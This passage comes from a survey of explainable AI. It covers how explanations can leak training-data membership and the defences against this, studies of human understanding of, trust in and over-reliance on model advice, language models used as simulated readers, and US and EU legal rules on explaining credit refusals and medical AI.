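| Attacker-derived | The attacker works it out from the model's ordinary outputs | Protecting those outputs too |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, intercepts or steals another person's report | Access controls, encryption and short storage periods |
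| Privileged access | An insider uses information from training or debugging | Restricting access to training data and model files |
| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simple model that approximates the original | Privacy tests before publication |

Attackers therefore still have several methods available when a service stops providing explanations. If the service does provide them, protecting only its ordinary outputs may not be enough. For example, the defence MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to prevent membership inference, but Liu and colleagues' attacks still had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 against it because they also used the explanations.

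### Defences and their cost

Reducing overfitting weakens the membership signal without altering the explanations. Shokri and colleagues' attacks became more accurate as the model trained for longer, so stopping training earlier can help, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

*Differential privacy* does offer a guarantee: adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's effect on training and adding noise. For any membership attack, it implies

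$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta.$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate, although the noise may still stop particular attacks.

The guarantee covers explanations computed only from the protected model, but not those that use the training records again, such as a counterfactual built from the nearest real person's record. It also does not protect a new customer's private details or prevent someone from copying the model.

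Differential privacy can also make a model less accurate. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study, accuracy on the brain recordings fell from 96% to 82% with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and to 90% with an $\varepsilon$ of 10. But when Huang and colleagues adapted pretrained image models with differential privacy, the models remained accurate, and the strongest attack they tested did little better than guessing in most settings.

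The effect on explanation quality is less clear. Huang and colleagues did not test it. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that counterfactuals stayed about as close to the original inputs, but this does not show that the advice is useful. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu's team found that practical versions of differential privacy could substantially damage explanations.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) alter the explanations instead of the model. If an explanation method has adjustable settings, they search for ones that leak less. Otherwise they limit extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and add noise. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training records that their attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The differentially private model used an $\varepsilon$ of 8, with a reported 10% loss in accuracy.

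| Explanation method | Default | DeepLeak | Differentially private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

LIME and SmoothGrad had resisted Shokri and colleagues' attacks, so the two methods' results here suggest that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. But some of the leakage in the default figures may reflect differences between datasets, because Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack with non-members from a different distribution than the members. When both came from the same distribution, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of training records across seven methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

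Ben Hmida and colleagues report that DeepLeak cuts leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduces explanation utility by at most 3.3% on average. However, they measure utility by local stability. An explanation that gave every feature zero would be perfectly stable and leak nothing, but would be useless. On photographs of traffic signs, adding noise alone improved the stability score of saliency maps by 88%, although noise contains no information about the model. The researchers rejected infidelity as a measure because its values varied too widely between methods. The study therefore does not show how much the protection reduces faithfulness.

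DeepLeak also provides no formal guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who does not adapt, but a real attacker might average several noisy explanations of the same output. They recommend removing the information an attacker needs while keeping what the intended reader needs. The lender could tell the applicant that income lowered their score and job tenure raised it, without giving the values, −2 and 5, that would let an attacker reconstruct the applicant's details.

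## Understanding and trust

An explanation can be useless to its reader even if it is faithful to the model and reveals nothing private. Readers may not understand the model any better, or they may understand it but make worse decisions with its help.

Suppose a loan officer works with a model that recommends approving or refusing each applicant. The officer *understands* the model to the extent that they know how it behaves, including on applications it has not yet scored. *Trust* is the officer's attitude towards the model, and *reliance* is what they do with its recommendations. The model is *trustworthy* if it can do what the officer trusts it to do. These often do not occur together. An officer may distrust a model but follow it because the bank requires them to, and understanding a model may lead an officer to distrust it.

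*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2020) defines trust as believing that a model will keep to a *contract*, meaning some particular behaviour, and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract need not be high accuracy. Suppose a model is right about all 50 salaried applicants and wrong about all 50 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. But an officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for the salaried applicants, do the opposite for the others, and always be right. An explanation that revealed the pattern would make the model useful without changing it.

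In their terms, trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A polished interface can also raise trust. Well-funded projects often have both a good interface and a good model, so people who trust a model because of its interface may never be disappointed. Their trust is still unwarranted, because it would remain if the model got worse. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The study of dog-breed classifiers with planted shortcuts followed much the same plan.

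Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions that many experiments ignore. People must have something to lose, so asking whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They also need sound ideas about how to do the task before they can judge the model's reasoning. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer treatment without knowing whether the tree is a good one.

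### Predicting what the model will do

The easiest way to compare explanations is to show people two and ask which is better, but this measures preference rather than understanding. Simulation tests ask people to predict the model's output, so their answers can be marked right or wrong. In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) treats both as rigorous tests of faithfulness as well. A poor result is ambiguous, however, because the explanation may be wrong or just hard to follow.

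Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that an explanation can reveal a model's answer to people who are being tested on predicting it. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to the input can copy the answer. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by solving the task themselves.

Their own experiment avoided both problems. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so knowing the correct answer did not help. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or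 negative, and the other used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
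| Anchor (an if-then rule) | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on the census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

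A good explanation would need to help people predict how a model's output changes when its input changes, and one Anchor explanation failed to do this. The model rated a review positive, and the explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and some other words were changed, and the model rated it negative. The explanation gave participants no help in predicting this because its rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

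### Understanding the model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that is easier to understand leads to better decisions. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the full calculation or only the result. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation could cause differences between the groups.

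People who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the result of the eight-feature model. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's estimates unchanged.

Seeing how the model calculated prices made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this rule stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. They also made worse estimates of the selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

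Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual layout. When they added a note pointing out the layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the calculation also corrected the error better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model. This makes sense because someone who knows the rule can predict the inflated price, but has to notice the odd combination of rooms to realise it is wrong.

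### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so newer studies often ask language models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this approach to test how well 18 language models explain themselves. A model answered a question about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real record that differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

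$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the averages don't show. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

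Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that a different model could supply, so a high score does not show that an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning.

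In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that makes general knowledge less useful for predicting an agent's behaviour. They trained three agents to play Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. An assistant explains an agent's behaviour in each of 41 scenarios. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions of how the agent would act if the game state were changed. The researchers then make each change, run the agent and count the correct predictions.

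An assistant that turned the output of SHAP and other tools into prose explanations of a game-playing agent scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 17% of the predictions made from its explanations were correct. This rose to 46% when the assistant first tested doubtful claims in its draft by changing the game state and running the agent. When it was asked to reflect on the draft without running tests, 18% of the predictions were correct.

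The benchmark may favour this method because both change the state and observe the agent. The predictions also depend on the claims in each explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims has easier tests. The evaluation had no human participants.

The same study shows why the agents needed unusual goals. On the COMPAS data, a language model that never examined the classifier wrote explanations that scored 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. It could rely on information about rearrest from its training. After the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the score fell to 0.54.

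Developers can also train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt-editing experiments to train models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. The models' predictions improved on new kinds of prompt, including exam questions with planted hints. Training the models to explain their behaviour in open-ended text gave mixed results.

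People seem to gain much less from such explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. For example, the follow-up to a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was about a sports car. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time when they saw only GPT-4's original answer and 63.4% when they also saw its explanation. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could be due to chance.

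On a larger set of questions, explanations raised a stronger language model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31. Some of these gains may come from the scoring, because the models could apparently decline to guess. But even on the questions the volunteers answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with language models are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people.

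The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and that they did badly when a convincing detail was irrelevant to it. One person read a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs and took it as a sign of how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People usually predict a model's output for some further purpose. The loan officer, for example, wants to know when to follow the model's advice. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and *under-reliance* is the share of correct advice that they reject.

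Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and explanations make a person follow its answers 90% of the time instead of 70%, whether the answers are right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% |

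A study that reported only accuracy would show a 12-point gain, even though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. They would have been right 80% of the time by always following the model.

More generally, if the model is right with probability $p$, and a person follows a share $a$ of its right advice and a share $b$ of its wrong advice, then on yes-or-no cases

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

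The person beats the model only if they reject more wrong advice than right advice. In the example, someone who follows 90% of the right advice rejects eight correct recommendations, so they need to reject at least nine of the 20 wrong ones.

These measures count any agreement as reliance, although the person might have given the same answer without the model. To separate the two, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment and calculated the *weight of advice*,

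$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. They found no meaningful difference between people who saw the two-feature calculation and people who saw only the result of the eight-feature model.

### What explanations do to decisions

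Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had seemed to work in many earlier studies because the AI was much more accurate than the people, as in the example. Anything that made people follow the AI more therefore raised their accuracy. The first three rows of the table come from those studies, and the last comes from Bansal and colleagues' own experiment.

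| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. They earned money for every correct answer and a bonus for high totals. On the reviews, they could not earn the bonus by following the AI blindly.

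On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not contribute to this improvement. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words that supported the answer. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either.

The overall figures hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

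They also tried presenting the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because those who doubted the advice still had to find the right answer themselves.

Professionals can be misled in the same way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point change in their accuracy with advice from two kinds of model.

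| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps could have exposed such biases by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did not significantly reduce the harm. Clinicians would have been much better off with no advice than with biased advice and an explanation.

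Meta-analyses have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and explanations made no significant difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) also found no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. These averages cover many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations could still help.

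Explanations by language models can have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. In the bar exam study, accurate but irrelevant detail had a similar effect.

### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

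Many studies skip these measurements and ask people how much they trust the model or like the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such ratings with how well people made decisions about the nutrition in meals. The ratings did not predict performance, even on the same task. Results from a simulation test, in which people predicted the AI's output, did not predict performance on real decisions either. Simulatability is good evidence that people understand a model, but evaluators cannot assume it leads to better decisions.

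Other experiments found the same gap between ratings and performance:

- In Bansal and colleagues' study, 63% of people found the AI useful on the logic questions when expert explanations adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% who saw only its confidence. Their accuracy did not differ significantly.
- In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose by two percentage points.
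- Hase and Bansal asked people to rate how well each explanation of a film review's classification showed the model's reasons. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there may be no connection.
- In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people said they were more confident in the model when they saw the two-feature calculation, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

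A likely reason is that ratings mostly measure plausibility. Someone persuaded by an explanation to accept a wrong diagnosis is as satisfied as someone persuaded to accept a right one, at least until they learn the outcome. Hase and Bansal's participants did not rate explanations significantly lower when the model was wrong. This was as intended, since they had been told to rate only how well an explanation showed the model's reasons, but it also means that a high rating does not indicate that the advice is correct.

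### Making advice cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the advice, and that most explanations do not. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but a person still has to read the whole review to know whether it is favourable. By contrast, if a language model explains that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13, checking the multiplication is easier than finding the factors.

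The check is valid even if the model never used the factorisation to reach its answer. On this account, an explanation can support a good decision without being faithful. Such an explanation would not help someone predict how the model will behave on other numbers.

The main evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023). Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not affect over-reliance, because people could check the answer almost as easily without them. On hard mazes, an explanation that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. People also followed wrong advice less often when the reward for being right was larger.

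These results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Bansal and colleagues' AI was wrong about 16% of the beer reviews, and each correct answer earned 5 cents. Catching every mistake would therefore add only 0.8 cents per review on average, excluding the bonus for high totals, and a review took about 17 seconds. Following the advice without checking may be a sensible use of time in such conditions. Poorly paid online tasks may therefore overstate how much people over-rely on AI when mistakes have serious consequences, although the clinicians' results show that expertise alone does not prevent over-reliance.

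The language-model experiment with 308 people also fits this account. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources they could consult, or when the explanation contained a contradiction they could notice by reading it. In the pricing experiment, a note about an apartment's odd layout had a similar effect because it directed people to the fact they needed to check.

The account also implies that even a good explanation cannot let anyone verify, at the time of the decision, that an applicant will default or that a defendant will be rearrested. It can at most reveal a bad reason for the prediction, which helps only if the reader recognises the reason as bad. Doctors could recognise the problem with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

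## How evaluation needs vary by application

A doctor may recognise a bad reason in a pneumonia model, while an applicant reading a refusal letter usually can't tell whether the lender's reasons are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected such differences to follow a pattern. They proposed four factors that might determine what kind of explanation a task needs:

- *Scope.* An applicant wants the reason for one refusal. Someone checking a lender for bias, or an astronomer studying what governs the formation of galaxies, needs to know the patterns in the whole model.
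- *What is left unspecified.* One person may be curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, and another may want assurance that they are safe in cities. A third may have a list of sensor readings that could send a car 10 cm off the road. The third person has the most precise question.
- *Time.* A clinician at the bedside or an operator running a plant must understand an explanation quickly. A scientist may have days.
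- *Expertise.* Specialists may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. An ethicist at the same hospital may care more about whether decisions are ethical.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

These factors are hypotheses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a way to discover such factors from data. Each row of a matrix would be a real task, each column an explanation method, and each entry a measure of how well people did the task with that method. One entry might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers would then look for a few numbers describing each task and each method that reproduce the entries:

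$$M_{tm}\approx u_t\cdot v_m.$$

Here $M_{tm}$ is performance on task $t$ with method $m$, and $u_t$ and $v_m$ are short lists of numbers describing the task and the method. If two tasks had similar $u_t$, a method that worked for one should work for the other, much as a film service recommends films that similar viewers liked.

With 20 tasks, ten methods and two numbers in each list, the matrix has 200 entries but only 56 independent quantities to estimate. In principle, researchers could run fewer than half of the experiments and predict the rest. Running all 200 experiments with 100 people each, about as many as Bansal and colleagues used in each condition, would take 20,000 participants, many of them specialists.

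Nobody appears to have built such a matrix from real tasks. Hase and Bansal's study of two classifiers and five kinds of explanation resembles a small part of one, but its participants predicted a model's outputs instead of doing a real job, and its margins of error were wide.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao and colleagues surveyed specialists and crowd workers about which qualities of an explanation matter for uses such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. Such ratings can help an evaluator decide what to measure, but they don't show which method improves performance. For now, evaluators have to work from the details of each application.

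### Credit: reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The applicant is usually a layperson with time to study the notice, who may then correct an error, contest the decision or try to qualify later. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The reasons must be faithful to the lender's model to serve either purpose.

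The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), officially interprets the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually scored, and it must not leave out any principal reason. It need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see its relevance. The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

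The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. The two can produce different letters, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 25 |
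| Repayment record | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income, by 10 points, when compared with people who just passed, and on repayment record, by 15 points, when compared with all applicants. The regulation allows a letter based on either comparison.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but a complex model may combine factors so that the effect of one depends on another. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

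Shanklin and colleagues applied their framework for faithfulness measures to this procedure and proved that it selects the same letters as a version of faithfulness correlation, which favours a letter if replacing more of the factors it names tends to lower the applicant's risk score further. They then asked whether the law and its purposes justify two of the procedure's choices.

The first is the reference profile. Nair and colleagues illustrated their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, though they also discussed others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. The letter has to explain why this application failed, and one of the regulator's methods uses applicants who only just passed. Comparing the applicant with an unusually strong one could highlight a shortfall that did not matter for approval.

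The second choice, how to divide joint effects, is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
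|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off and the utilisation figure is wrong. Correcting it would get the application approved, but the applicant would have no reason to check it because the letter doesn't mention utilisation.

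Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case, but not when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting one fault then changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to rank interacting factors. In their example, a letter with four reasons would name all the factors and avoid the problem. Lenders could also test each letter by correcting the factors one at a time and in pairs, then checking whether it omits an important change.

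### What changed in American credit rules

Circulars from 2022 and 2023 confirmed that these duties apply to complex models. According to an archived CFPB announcement (2025), lenders must give specific reasons even when a "black-box" model makes them hard to identify, and the sample checklists of reasons are not exhaustive. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders using complex models still have to give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

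The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect that July, made a more substantial change. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately burdened a protected group without a legitimate justification. The bureau argues that the Act's text contains no language about effects. The earlier regulation relied on congressional reports, which did endorse the test. Opponents, including the National Consumer Law Center in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, point to 50 years of consistent practice.

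The Supreme Court has not decided the question for this Act, though it has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act. Civil rights and community development groups sued over the rule in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their case as the second such suit.

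The new rule keeps the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating protected groups differently. But a letter that gives one applicant a truthful reason, such as postcode, does not reveal a gap in approval rates between groups. The rule weakens the legal incentive to compare those rates, so an evaluator who cares about unequal outcomes should insist on that comparison separately.

### Credit: explanation rights in the European Union

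In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar refusal in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had denied an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It said that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

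The ruling therefore gives counterfactual explanations some legal support. An evaluator can test such an explanation by entering the changed data into the model and checking the result. This shows whether the explanation is right about the model, but not whether following it would make the customer more likely to pay.

The company had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court rejected a blanket exemption for trade secrets. A company that claims disclosure would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests. This could allow an expert to check an explanation against the model without the company having to publish the model.

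The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), someone affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human takes part in them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

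FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2026 as the date the Act generally applies. An amendment in July kept that date but postponed the requirements for one class of high-risk systems, which includes credit assessment according to a summary on Mondaq, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

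Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is outside those sections, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, does not list it among the 11 changes. The Article 86 right therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provision that classifies a credit model as high-risk is postponed, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR right is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated decision.

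### Medicine: validation before explanation?

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development for intensive care units. When a unit is full, its coordinators must decide which patients can move to another ward. The system predicts each patient's remaining length of stay and explains the prediction, but a person makes the decision.

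A coordinator with a new patient waiting has little time to examine a chart of attributions, but the developers and the hospital have months before the system enters use. The coordinator needs an explanation that improves a quick decision about one patient, while the developers need one that reveals faults that could affect many.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify individual decisions, and they recommend thorough validation instead. In the experiment with 457 clinicians, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice, which supports their doubts. Doctors also use some treatments without fully understanding how they work, because trials have established that the treatments are effective.

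Validation, however, can only test how well a model predicts the outcomes recorded in its data. Suppose hospitals have often moved patients out of intensive care early because they needed the beds. A model may learn that a crowded unit predicts a short stay. Its predictions would be accurate on records from other crowded hospitals, but they would partly reflect past bed shortages rather than whether patients were ready to leave. An explanation that listed occupancy as a factor would let a developer spot the problem, just as doctors spotted the asthma problem by reading the pneumonia model.

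After finding the fault, the hospital still needs to know whether using the system improves patient outcomes. It could assign some units to use the system and others to continue as before, then compare deaths and emergency returns to intensive care. Such a trial tests the system as it is used, including how coordinators respond to its advice. Validation should therefore take priority over explanations as evidence for adopting a system. Explanations are most useful earlier, for helping to choose which patients and conditions the validation should cover.

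American law exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that a clinician facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time for such a review. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but the condition remains in the statute.

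Hummel and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, to give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output, and to allow human oversight. For high-risk AI in regulated products, these requirements apply from August 2028, according to FPF. The Act contains little about what clinicians themselves need. Hummel and colleagues conclude that explanations can help with compliance but are not enough on their own. A hospital could meet the transparency requirement without learning whether coordinators make better decisions.

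### Science: an explanation as a hypothesis

A scientist can use an explanation to decide what to investigate next. The scientist is an expert with plenty of time, and a wrong hypothesis may lead only to a failed experiment. Causality matters most because the scientist wants to use the model to learn about the world.

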